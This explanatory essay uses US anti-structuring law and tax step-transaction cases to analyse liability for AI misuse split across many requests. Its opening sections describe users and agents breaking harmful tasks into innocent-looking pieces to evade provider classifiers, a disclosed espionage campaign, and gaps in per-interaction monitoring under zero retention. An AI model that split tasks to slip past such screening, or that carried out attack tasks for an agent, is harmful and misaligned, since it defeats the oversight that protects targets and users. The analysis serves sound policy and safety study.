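# What laws against splitting transactions teach about responsibility for AI misuse spread over many requests

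## How lawful-looking steps can add up to a prohibited whole

Splitting means dividing one course of conduct into parts that each look permitted. It works because many legal rules apply to a single act, such as a deposit, sale or shipment. A person can avoid such a rule by spreading the conduct over several acts, none of which breaks it. The standard example is cash. A US bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) with the government when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Someone who deposits $27,000 in banknotes as $9,000 on each of three days doesn't trigger the report, although the bank receives the same amount as it would from a single deposit.

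Users can split requests to AI models in the same way. Companies that run these models refuse some requests, such as help breaking into a stranger's computer network. A user can instead make a series of smaller requests, many of which a network administrator might make on an ordinary working day, and combine the answers. Legislatures and courts have dealt with splitting in banking and tax for decades, and their experience bears on whether the user or the company should answer for the resulting harm.

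Whether lawful-looking steps add up to something prohibited often depends on the unit being judged, which could be a message, a conversation, an account or a whole plan. Criminal law can judge several acts together. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute of 1962 that many US states have followed in part, defines "conduct" to include, "where relevant, a series of acts and omissions". The definition does not say when a series is relevant, and most of the disputes are about that.

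### What an AI provider can see

The smallest unit is the message, in which a user types a request, or prompt, and the model returns an answer. The provider (the company that offers the model to users) can run both through a classifier, an automated program that sorts text into acceptable and suspect. A conversation is a series of messages in one thread. The model needs the earlier messages to continue sensibly, so they are sent again with each new one, and a classifier can read them too. An account groups many conversations under one login or one paying customer. The provider can compare Thursday's conversation with Monday's only if it kept some record of Monday's.

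Many businesses use AI models through an API, which lets their own software send the requests. This loosens the link between an account and a person. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers on criminal liability, gives the example of a bank that builds another company's model into its customer-service chat. The bank can watch those exchanges, but the provider has only one account for perhaps thousands of users.

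OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default to catch abuse. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers, but they then become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. There are some exceptions, such as images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI still keeps.

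An agent is a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a web browser. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes research agents that choose the means while the human user sets the purpose. One human instruction can therefore produce hundreds of requests that no human wrote, and anyone screening them may be unable to see the purpose in most of them. Agents can also delegate parts of a task to each other. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from session to session.

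Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, resells access to Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, through a service named Bedrock. Under Bedrock's zero-retention setting, AWS does not write requests or answers to durable storage or share them with the model's maker, and it blocks calls to any model that requires retention. To use certain models, the customer has to choose a different setting, which has AWS keep data and share it with the maker.

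In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the attackers had broken their work into small tasks that looked innocent one at a time. Pieces like these can sit in one conversation or be spread across several conversations, accounts or providers. If they are all in one conversation, a classifier that reads the whole conversation has access to all of them. To connect pieces from separate conversations on one account, the provider needs stored records. If the pieces are spread across several accounts, it also needs some reason to think that the accounts belong together. Stolen logins make this harder, because the activity then appears under an innocent customer's name. If the pieces go to different providers, no single company has them all, and only sharing between companies, or an investigator with access to the user's own files, could bring them together.

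OpenAI and Anthropic both concede that screening one exchange at a time misses some misuse spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only over several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same point about tasks spread over sessions and accounts. Each company was announcing a new monitoring product and so had a reason to emphasize the problem, but each was also admitting a gap in its existing safeguards.

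Anthropic's first answer was to keep data for 30 days, starting with its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept. Its second answer entered public beta in November 2026 and leaves the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's own security staff, and no Anthropic employee reads the content. Pogorelec reports that the cloud company operates the safeguards on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments. OpenAI's version also keeps content away from its staff, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. A provider may now run the detector and know very little about what it detected, which matters for any rule that depends on what the provider knew.

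Reviewing an account's requests together can clear a user of suspicion as well as reveal misuse. A question about a software flaw is less suspicious when the same account has spent a month repairing that software.

### Two legal techniques

Lawmakers have responded to splitting in two basic ways. One is to make the splitting itself an offence, as the US does with structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to evade a reporting rule. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids a person, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, to cause or attempt to cause a bank to fail to file a report. The person with $27,000 therefore commits an offence only if they make the three deposits in order to keep the bank from reporting, and they commit it even if the attempt fails.

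The other technique is aggregation, which treats several acts as one when applying a legal rule. The CTR rule already adds up a day's cash, so $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon count as $11,000, which must be reported. Under the step-transaction doctrine, tax judges go further and treat connected steps as a single transaction, then tax the result.

Aggregation rules and bans on splitting have different weaknesses. A ban on splitting requires evidence of intent, and a person who makes small deposits for an ordinary reason looks from the outside exactly like one who is hiding something. Aggregation doesn't require evidence of intent, but somebody has to decide which transactions to count together and over what period. Anyone who knows those limits can avoid them, as a depositor does by waiting until the next day, so a legal system has good reason to use both techniques.

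For AI, the first technique would mean prohibiting people from splitting a request to get it past a provider's screening. The second would mean judging the conversation, the account or the plan as a whole. Aggregation looks harder here than in banking, because a clerk can add up dollars and compare the total with a threshold, but someone has to judge what forty questions about chemistry amount to.

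### States of mind

Criminal law grades blame by mental state. US federal statutes use no uniform set of terms, but courts often look to the four levels in the Model Penal Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), from the US Congress's research arm, explains them with a glass on a crowded rooftop restaurant:

- Purpose: a patron throws the glass at a rival team's fan below, wanting to hit that fan.
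- Knowledge: the patron drops it onto a crowd, practically certain that it will hit someone, though hitting someone is not the aim.
- Recklessness: the patron sets it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will get knocked off, and leaves it there. It falls and hits someone.
- Negligence: the patron sets it on the same ledge without thinking of the risk, which a reasonable person would have noticed.

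Strict liability, the level below these, applies regardless of the defendant's mental state. A town rule would impose it by fining any patron whose glass went over the edge, however it got there. Real examples usually involve dangerous things, such as explosives and toxic substances, that people should expect to be regulated. Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of purpose is enough where the offence requires only recklessness.

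Wilfulness does not fit neatly on this ladder because the four rungs concern facts and consequences, while wilfulness, in its common federal meaning, requires the defendant to know that the conduct was unlawful. *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021) sets out the term's range of meanings. In some statutes it means little more than acting on purpose rather than by accident. Under the common meaning, the defendant must know in a general way that the conduct is unlawful, but need not be able to name the statute. For highly technical laws, courts have required knowledge of the specific duty, as the US Supreme Court did for tax crimes in *Cheek v. United States*. It is easiest to think of wilfulness as a requirement added to knowledge, and how much it demands depends on the statute.

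A depositor who keeps each payment under $10,000 so that the bank will not report it has a purpose to evade, even if he has no idea that doing so is a crime. He would not be guilty under a statute that also requires wilfulness, in the sense of knowing that the conduct is illegal.

Foster notes that every federal appeals circuit accepts wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, and that it has two basic conditions. The defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness or recklessness is not enough. A typical example is a driver who smells the dryer sheets that smugglers use to mask the odour of drugs and never looks in the boot.

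### Who answers, and on what proof

Primary liability falls on the person who commits a wrong, while secondary liability is responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. A user who commits a crime with an AI model's help is a primary offender, and according to Just Security, the involvement of AI leaves the analysis of that user's guilt essentially unchanged. The AI provider's liability, if any, is usually secondary.

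Federal criminal law makes a helper liable to the same punishment as a principal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting*, but the mental requirement is demanding. The Ninth Circuit's *Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(a))*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires that the defendant acted with the knowledge and intention of helping the other person commit the specific crime. A second branch of the statute covers a person who commits an offence entirely through others whom he commands or dupes. The Congressional Research Service explains that this branch involves one guilty party and an "innocent agent". This is close to the case of a schemer who gives each of several unwitting helpers one harmless-looking piece. Both branches require a completed offence.

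No general federal statute creates civil liability for aiding and abetting, so Congress has to provide for it law by law. The Supreme Court has also read secondary liability narrowly. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under an antiterrorism statute, it required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, it held that an internet provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued for keeping other forms of secondary liability open, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes. AIPLA, an association of intellectual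 property lawyers, had argued for the same position in its own brief. *Cox* is a copyright ruling, and how far its reasoning applies in other fields is debatable.

Criminal cases also require stronger proof than most civil cases, where a preponderance of the evidence is enough, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* restates the constitutional rule that prosecutors must prove every fact that makes up the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

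Splitting a transaction makes the difference between the civil and criminal standards of proof matter more. Suppose a case depends on showing that three accounts all belong to the defendant, and each is 90 per cent likely to, independently of the others. The probability that all three do is about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That would be enough for a civil claim but would leave a criminal jury with a real doubt. Courts do not calculate like this, and in practice the evidence for one account often supports the evidence for another, but each additional piece of the transaction is one more thing to prove.

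### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes and judgments show which standard lawmakers and judges chose and the reasons they gave, but not whether the standard worked. Enforcement records are better evidence of that. They show who got caught, how often the cases succeeded and how many harmless people the rule affected, but they omit people who split transactions without being caught. In detection experiments, researchers plant the misuse themselves, so they can count what a monitor missed, but invented misuse may not resemble the real kind.

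Case reports from AI companies describe real misuse, but the companies choose the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such a report can establish that a pattern exists, but not reliably how common it is, since operations that nobody noticed are missing. Lawsuits can make internal documents public, but a complaint contains one side's allegations until a court rules on them. Legal scholarship supplies arguments about what the rule should be. Mukherjee and Chang, for instance, argue that liability law assumes a harmful act can be traced to a person, and that agents break this assumption by entangling human and machine contributions. Whether agents do so in a given case of splitting is a factual question, and the answer depends heavily on which records somebody kept.

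## Statutes and rulings on splitting cash transactions

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to reduce secrecy in banking, because criminals were increasingly using banks to move money, according to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The Act lets the Secretary of the Treasury decide which cash transactions must be reported and by whom, and Treasury regulations set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972. The Secretary could have made customers report too, but put the duty on banks alone. This caused trouble for years, because a customer who split a payment so that the bank had nothing to report had not broken any reporting duty of his own.

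### Adding up a day's cash

A bank has to add up a day's cash transactions only if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that together they exceed $10,000. It totals deposits and withdrawals separately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, the bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches and count a deposit made at night or over a weekend as made on the next business day. If someone deposits $6,000 on Saturday and another $6,000 on Monday, both count as Monday deposits, and the bank has to report the $12,000 total if it knows that both sums are theirs.

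A lot depends on what "knows" means, which the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, has defined. Under FinCEN's ruling *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992), a bank's knowledge includes that of any partner, director, officer or employee, and that of any existing system, automated or manual, that lets the bank add transactions together. In one example, a man deposits $7,000 and comes back later the same day to give the same teller $5,000 for a different account. The teller realises that the total is over $10,000 and prepares a report. In another, an internal auditor reads the previous day's records and finds five deposits to a department store's account, made at three offices and totalling $25,000. The store was exempt only up to $17,000 a day, so the bank must file.

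FinCEN's definition of knowledge covers the systems a bank already has, but does not by itself require the bank to build a better one. Applied to an AI provider, the definition would treat the provider as knowing that a user's requests were connected if its software had connected them, even if no employee had looked at the result.

A bank sometimes has to use judgement to decide whose cash transactions to add together. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 into his own account and, later that day, $6,000 into his employer's. The same person made both deposits, so a bank that is aware of both must report them. Banks presume that two companies with one owner are separate persons, but a bank can abandon that presumption if, for example, the companies share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly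 pays the other's bills from its account. The bank decides based on what it learns in the ordinary course of business, and FinCEN concedes that no single rule fits every situation.

Casinos have a similar rule based on the "gaming day". The Code of Federal Regulations treats a casino as knowing what any employee learns on the job, including from the casino's own books.

The count still stops at the end of the business day, so it misses cash that a customer spreads over several days.

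### The gap before 1986

In the early 1980s even the one-day rule was unclear. The regulations defined a cash transaction as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another and did not expressly require banks to add separate transfers together. *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 ruling by the First Circuit federal appeals court, describes Treasury's amendment on that point as recent. It also summarises several cases in which customers had exploited the uncertainty, mostly by buying cashier's checks, which a bank draws on its own funds.

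The defendant in *Anzalone* (1985) was one of these customers. He bought three checks for $8,500 each on a single day in November 1980, from three tellers at two branches of one bank. He then bought nine more, totaling $75,000, on nine separate days. The First Circuit overturned his conviction because the law did not require customers to report anything. He also could not have aided a crime by the bank, because the bank did not know he was splitting transactions and so had committed no crime.

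Appeals courts elsewhere also ruled for defendants. In *Varbel* (1986), the defendant converted $50,000 in three days by buying six checks from six banks. In *Denemark* (1986), the defendant bought 14 checks for about $9,900 each from 14 institutions.

Prosecutors did win some of these cases. The defendant in *Tobon-Builes* (1983) had turned about $185,200 into roughly 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, under various names, some of them false. No offence specifically covered splitting transactions, so prosecutors used two general statutes. One punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from a federal agency by a trick or scheme, and the other punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the conviction.

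Three years later, in *Denemark*, the same court reached the opposite result. The two defendants had acted similarly, but on ten visits Tobon-Builes had bought two $9,000 checks at once, and the bank had a duty to report the $18,000 total. Denemark never bought more than one check from any institution, so he kept no bank from filing a required report. A customer's guilt thus tended to depend on whether a bank had a duty to report, and the people who split their transactions most thoroughly were the least likely to be convicted.

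### What § 5324 prohibits

Congress closed the gap in October 1986 by making structuring an offence in itself. A Senate committee explained that the new provision, 31 U.S.C. § 5324, would "codify *Tobon-Builes* and like cases" and negate the effect of the three decisions that had favoured defendants. Before the vote, a senator asked Justice Department lawyers whether they could have proved a wilful violation in those three cases if the ban had existed. They said yes, because the defendants' statements indicated that they had split the transactions to avoid the reports.

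The section forbids three things when a person does them for the purpose of evading the reporting rules:

- causing a bank not to file a required report, or attempting to;
- causing a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement, or attempting to;
- structuring a transaction, helping someone else to structure one, or attempting either.

Congress later amended the U.S. Code to extend the ban to the cash reports that other businesses file and to money that people take across the border. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the person structures transactions while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

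Treasury regulations, which FinCEN (2025) restates, define structuring as conducting or attempting cash transactions for the purpose of evading the CTR requirements. The person can act alone or with others, and the transactions can be in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and in any manner. The total need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day, so the ban covers conduct that the one-day count misses. The definition is so broad that only the purpose requirement keeps it from covering ordinary banking.

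The Senate committee gave examples to show the limits of liability. A person who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 checks, at two banks or on two days, is liable if he does it so that the banks will not have to report, but not if he does it for any other reason. Someone who splits $2,000 into four lots of $500 is not liable either, since nobody would have had to report the full $2,000.

A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant knew about the bank's reporting duty, because a person cannot set out to evade a rule he doesn't know about. The prosecutor does not have to prove where the money came from. Money laundering, which Congress made a separate crime in the same 1986 law, involves the proceeds of unlawful activity, but structuring can involve lawful money such as wages, an inheritance or a shop's takings. In the leading case, the government never suggested that the defendant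 had obtained his cash unlawfully.

### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

On the evening of 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Nevada, which gave him a week to pay. He returned on the due date with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. An official explained that the casino had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the full amount without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to the local banks.

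The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He and his wife went from one bank to the next buying checks for $9,500. At some banks they asked for two checks, one for each of them, and cancelled when the staff said the bank would have to file a report. He paid the casino $76,000 in checks, equivalent to eight at $9,500. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more, and the couple bought another five themselves within a week.

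The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was a crime. The jury convicted him and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four in January 1994.

Section 5324 required only a purpose to evade, but the penalty for breaking it came from § 5322, which applied to anyone "willfully violating" the Act's reporting rules. The case turned on the meaning of "willfully." Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that because § 5324 already required the purpose to evade, "willfully" had to require something more, which was knowledge that the structuring was unlawful. She argued that appeals courts had consistently read the word as requiring a purpose to disobey the law when they applied § 5322 to the Act's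 other duties, and that its meaning should not change according to which rule the defendant had broken.

The government answered that people don't structure transactions innocently. It argued that anyone who sets out to evade a report has a bad purpose, which is all that wilfulness requires. Ginsburg replied that the owner of a small business might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might make small deposits because they feared that bank reports would attract burglars, or to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The government had conceded at oral argument that, without a special exemption, the business owner could be prosecuted.

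She also pointed to forms of splitting that the law had long allowed. In 1873 the Court accepted that a careful man could avoid a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more by paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks. At the time of the *Ratzlaf* case, a taxpayer could give someone $10,000 on 31 December and the same again the next day without reporting either gift. A person familiar with these practices might not guess that splitting a cash deposit was a felony. Treasury had proposed making banks tell their customers about the ban, but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

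Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent, which three other justices joined, started from the rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. In his view, a person who knows about the reporting requirement and acts to evade it is acting wilfully in the usual sense. Such a person can't complain of a lack of warning either, since he knows the government regulates large cash transactions.

Blackmun rejected the comparison with tax law, which is full of thresholds, many meant to influence behavior, and leaves room for legitimate avoidance. But someone who splits a cash deposit deprives the government of the information that the reporting rule exists to obtain. He doubted that the business owner in Ginsburg's example would be guilty, because a person with legitimate business reasons for making frequent deposits has no purpose to evade. This does not fully answer the example, because the owner's only stated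 reason is to keep reports away from the tax authorities.

He had good evidence of what Congress wanted. The Senate committee's $18,000 example mentioned only an intent to keep the banks from having to report. Ten appeals courts had held that the government did not need to prove the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. Only the First Circuit had disagreed, and even it accepted reckless disregard of the law in place of actual knowledge. The majority admitted that the legislative history contained "contrary indications", but would not use them to cloud a text it considered clear. It added that any doubt should be resolved in the defendant's favor.

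The two sides also disagreed about the practical effect. Blackmun predicted that prosecutions would become difficult or impossible in most cases, while Ginsburg thought juries could infer knowledge of illegality from conduct, as they already did for other reporting offences. Ratzlaf's conduct shows how hard that inference can be. He clearly wanted to avoid a report, since he cancelled a purchase on hearing the word. But the casino had proposed payment by check, provided the car and sent an employee along, so he could well have concluded that his actions were legal.

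### Congress removes wilfulness

Blackmun was largely right about the immediate effect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors, reports that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the ruling. Most courts had not required evidence that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, so investigators had generally not looked for it. Courts also applied the ruling retroactively, and many people with existing convictions began to challenge them.

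Ginsburg had noted that Congress could remove the requirement, and it did so within nine months. An amendment effective from 23 September 1994 gave § 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". The section no longer depends on § 5322 for its punishment, so the argument that won Ratzlaf's case no longer applies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements.

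The difference between the two tests is clearest when the deposits stay the same. Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four business days, for a total of $38,000. The table assumes that a court knows exactly what she knew and wanted.

| What the café owner knew and wanted | Under the *Ratzlaf* test | Since 23 September 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| She deposits each day's takings and has never heard of the CTR | Not guilty | Not guilty |
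| She knows about the CTR, but makes daily deposits only to avoid keeping cash on the premises overnight | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| She has $38,000 in a safe and splits it so that the bank will not report it, thinking this is legal | Not guilty | Guilty |
| She splits it because she fears that a report would attract burglars, and thinks this is legal | Not guilty | Guilty, on the wording of the statute |
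| She splits it to avoid a report, after a teller has told her that doing so is a crime | Guilty | Guilty |

The amendment changed the result for people who meant to avoid the report but did not know that this was a crime, including those in several of Ginsburg's sympathetic examples. The burglary case shows that a harmless motive is not necessarily a defence, because a person who wants to evade a report for an innocent reason can still have the purpose of evading it. Before 1986, the café owner would have committed no offence in any of the five cases under the reasoning of *Anzalone* if the bank did not know what she was doing.

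The bank's records could look the same in all five rows. Takings of exactly $9,500 four days running would be odd, and a jury may infer intent from such a pattern. But the best evidence in *Ratzlaf* was the couple's cancelled purchases, which were not part of the pattern. A legislature that banned splitting AI requests would likewise have to decide whether a user must know that splitting them is illegal.

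### When the bank must report a suspicion

None of the café owner's deposits triggers a CTR, but together they may require a suspicious activity report (SAR). A bank must file a SAR on several grounds, including when one or more transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone designed them to evade the reporting rules. FinCEN applies this test to a series of deposits as well as to a single one.

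Reason to suspect is an objective standard, while knowledge and suspicion depend on what somebody at the bank actually thought. A bank can fail the test without suspecting anything, if the facts it had should have made it suspicious. FinCEN confirmed in 2025 that amounts just under $10,000 are not enough by themselves. They would be more suspicious if, for instance, the café owner asked a teller how much she could deposit without paperwork and took back $3,000 when she heard the answer.

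This standard is much lower than the one for convicting the customer. A bank may have to report someone who turns out to have an innocent explanation, and it does nothing wrong by reporting her. It generally has 30 days to file the report after it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect at first.

Two further rules in the Act make a low standard workable. Section 5318(g) of Title 31 forbids the bank and its staff to tell the people involved in a transaction that it has been reported. A customer who knew could move the money or change her habits. The same subsection has a safe harbour that protects the bank and its staff from liability to the customer for making the report or not telling her about it. Without it, a bank that reported an innocent customer could be sued, for example for breach of confidence, and might prefer to wait for better evidence.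 These rules disadvantage the customer, who usually won't learn of the report and so cannot correct a mistake in it.

### Whose knowledge is the bank's?

The facts that would give a bank knowledge or suspicion may be divided among several employees. The First Circuit addressed this problem in *Bank of New England*. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch, handed one teller two to four checks at once, each made out to cash for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank filed no CTRs on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

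The government prosecuted McDonough, two former head tellers and the bank. McDonough and the tellers were acquitted on every charge, but the bank was convicted on 31 counts of wilfully failing to file.

The bank argued first that it had no fair warning that withdrawals like these were reportable. The court readily rejected this argument. The regulations applied to the physical transfer of cash, so the number of checks did not matter, and each time one teller had handed one customer more than $10,000 at once. *Anzalone* did not help the bank, because it involved separate transactions and a bank that did not know the customer was splitting them.

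The Act also had an aggregation rule for the bank's own failures to file. A single wilful failure was then a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $1,000, but it became a felony with a fine of up to $500,000 if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The court held that once the government had proved such a pattern, every failure within it was a felony, including those before the total passed $100,000. The Ninth Circuit's approach, which counted only the failures after that point, would have produced 21 felonies instead of 31.

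The most disputed part of the case was the judge's instruction on knowledge. She told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew within the scope of the job. She added that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, which is the doctrine of collective knowledge. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, she said, "the bank knows them all".

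The bank objected that the instruction let the jury convict it for poor internal communication. If two departments each hold half of a fact, nobody knows the whole fact, and the company is at most careless. The judge had defined wilfulness as a specific intent to disobey the law, which was supposed to exclude carelessness, and it is hard to see how an organisation can intend to disobey a requirement that nobody in it understands.

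The court replied that large companies deliberately divide their work, and the knowledge that goes with it, into small parts. If only a single person's knowledge counted, a company could escape a duty because of how it was organised. Since the Bank of New England had this structure, the court considered the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

That answer works for knowledge, but it doesn't explain how a company can have an intent that none of its employees has. The trial judge had dealt with intent separately. To find the bank wilful, the jury had to conclude either that some employee had wilfully failed to file a required report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. She told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff of the law, check on their compliance and respond to warnings. The second route doesn't require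 any individual to have a guilty mind, but it requires more than an isolated lapse such as a misdirected memo.

The bank's staff knew much more than scattered fragments. Both head tellers knew how McDonough made his withdrawals and knew that the bank had to file reports. Another former teller testified that one of the head tellers had once deliberately not filed because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that he was a bookmaker and suspected that he was trying to avoid the reports. In May 1983 the bank had sent branch managers and head tellers a memo saying that several transactions totalling more than $10,000 in one day were reportable. In August 1984 law-enforcement officers told the branch that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank could still have reported the latest one on time, but it did not.

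So the jury could have convicted without combining what different employees knew. *Bank of New England* is clear authority that a federal judge may give a collective-knowledge instruction, but its facts were so bad for the bank that it is a poor guide to what should happen when each employee knows only a harmless-looking piece. AI misuse might well take that form at a provider whose reviewers each see a different account.

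The 1994 amendment lowered the mental-state requirement for customers who split transactions but left it unchanged for the banks that handle their money. Prosecutors still use § 5322 to charge banks that fail to file reports, so they must still prove wilfulness. The U.S. Department of Justice says wilfulness should arguably require no more than knowledge of the reporting rules. But Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, argues that the stricter reading from *Ratzlaf* still applies to other wilful violations and could spread to a range of financial and regulatory offences.

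### The $10,000 line

The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since the reporting system began, as the Senate Banking Committee (2025) pointed out in support of a bill to change it. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act*, would have the Treasury raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that senior Treasury officials might themselves take steps to raise the thresholds. By September, the Treasury was considering higher limits that would also take account of how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

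If the threshold were $30,000, a customer who deposits $27,000 in three parts of $9,000 would have no CTR to evade, but the café owner with $38,000 still would. Legislators and judges have defined structuring in some detail, but the definition takes the threshold as given. Whether reporting at $10,000 catches enough serious crime to justify its effect on people like the café owner depends on what happened when the government enforced the rule.

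## Tax rulings that treat several steps as one transaction

Tax judges can deal with splitting by taxing the overall result of the steps, without needing a reporting threshold or a special offence. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), which involved a company that existed for six days.

### *Gregory v. Helvering*

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. But a company that was reorganising could distribute stock to its shareholders without an immediate tax, so she arranged a reorganisation:

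- On 18 September she had a new company, the Averill Corporation, set up in Delaware.
- Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her.
- On 24 September Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares, its only assets, to her.

She sold them immediately for $133,333.33. On her tax return she subtracted $57,325.45 as their cost and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue instead taxed her as if United had paid her a dividend of the whole sale price.

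The statute defined a reorganisation to include a transfer of assets from one corporation to another that the same stockholders controlled immediately afterwards. United's transfer to Averill fitted that definition exactly, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory because the companies and the transfers were all real. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). Judge Learned Hand agreed that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that a wish to avoid tax does not disqualify a transaction that Congress has exempted. But he thought a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes, so a transaction could match every term in the definition and still not be what Congress had meant to exempt.

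The Supreme Court agreed with Hand. It set Gregory's motive aside and considered whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". The exemption applied to stock distributed under "a plan of reorganization", which the justices took to mean reorganising a business. Averill never did any business, and nobody had intended it to. It existed only to transfer the shares from United to Gregory, so she owed the larger tax.

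Judges still disagree about what *Gregory* established. On a narrow reading, the justices only interpreted the word "reorganization" and found that the facts did not fit it. On a broader reading, they claimed a general power to deny tax benefits when someone follows the letter of the law only for tax reasons. Either way, the case is an early example of substance over form, the principle that courts judge a transaction by what people actually did rather than by its legal form.

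### Three tests for combining steps

*Gregory* did not explain how to tell when several steps belong together. Later courts developed three tests, which make up the step-transaction doctrine.

Under the binding commitment test, a court combines the steps only if the parties had a legal obligation to complete the later ones when they took the first. The leading case is *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). In 1961, Pacific Telephone gave its shareholders rights to buy about 57 per cent of a new subsidiary, and in 1963 it gave them rights to buy the rest. The shareholders could receive the 1961 rights tax-free only if the two distributions counted as one. The Supreme Court refused to combine them because Pacific had not been obliged to make the second distribution.

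Under the end result test, courts treat several steps as one transaction if the parties intended from the outset to take them all to reach a particular outcome. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969), the owners of Tenco sold their stock to Minute Maid, the juice maker, for cash, notes and Minute Maid stock. Minute Maid later merged Tenco into itself. It had not bound itself to do so, but the Court of Claims found that the merger had been part of the plan and treated the sale and the merger as a single reorganisation.

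Under the mutual interdependence test, a court considers whether one step would have been pointless without the others. In *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948), investors transferred a car maker's assets to a new corporation in return for all its common stock. Underwriters who sold preferred shares to the public later earned some of that common stock. The Tax Court treated the two steps as separate because the investors' exchange would have taken full effect even if the public had bought no preferred shares.

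The binding commitment test is objective, because it depends on what the parties were obliged to do. It is also the easiest to avoid, since people who trust each other can carry out a plan without a contract. The end result test depends on the parties' intent. The mutual interdependence test depends on how the steps are linked. It is more objective than the end result test, but a judge often has to know what the parties wanted before deciding whether a step would have been pointless without the others.

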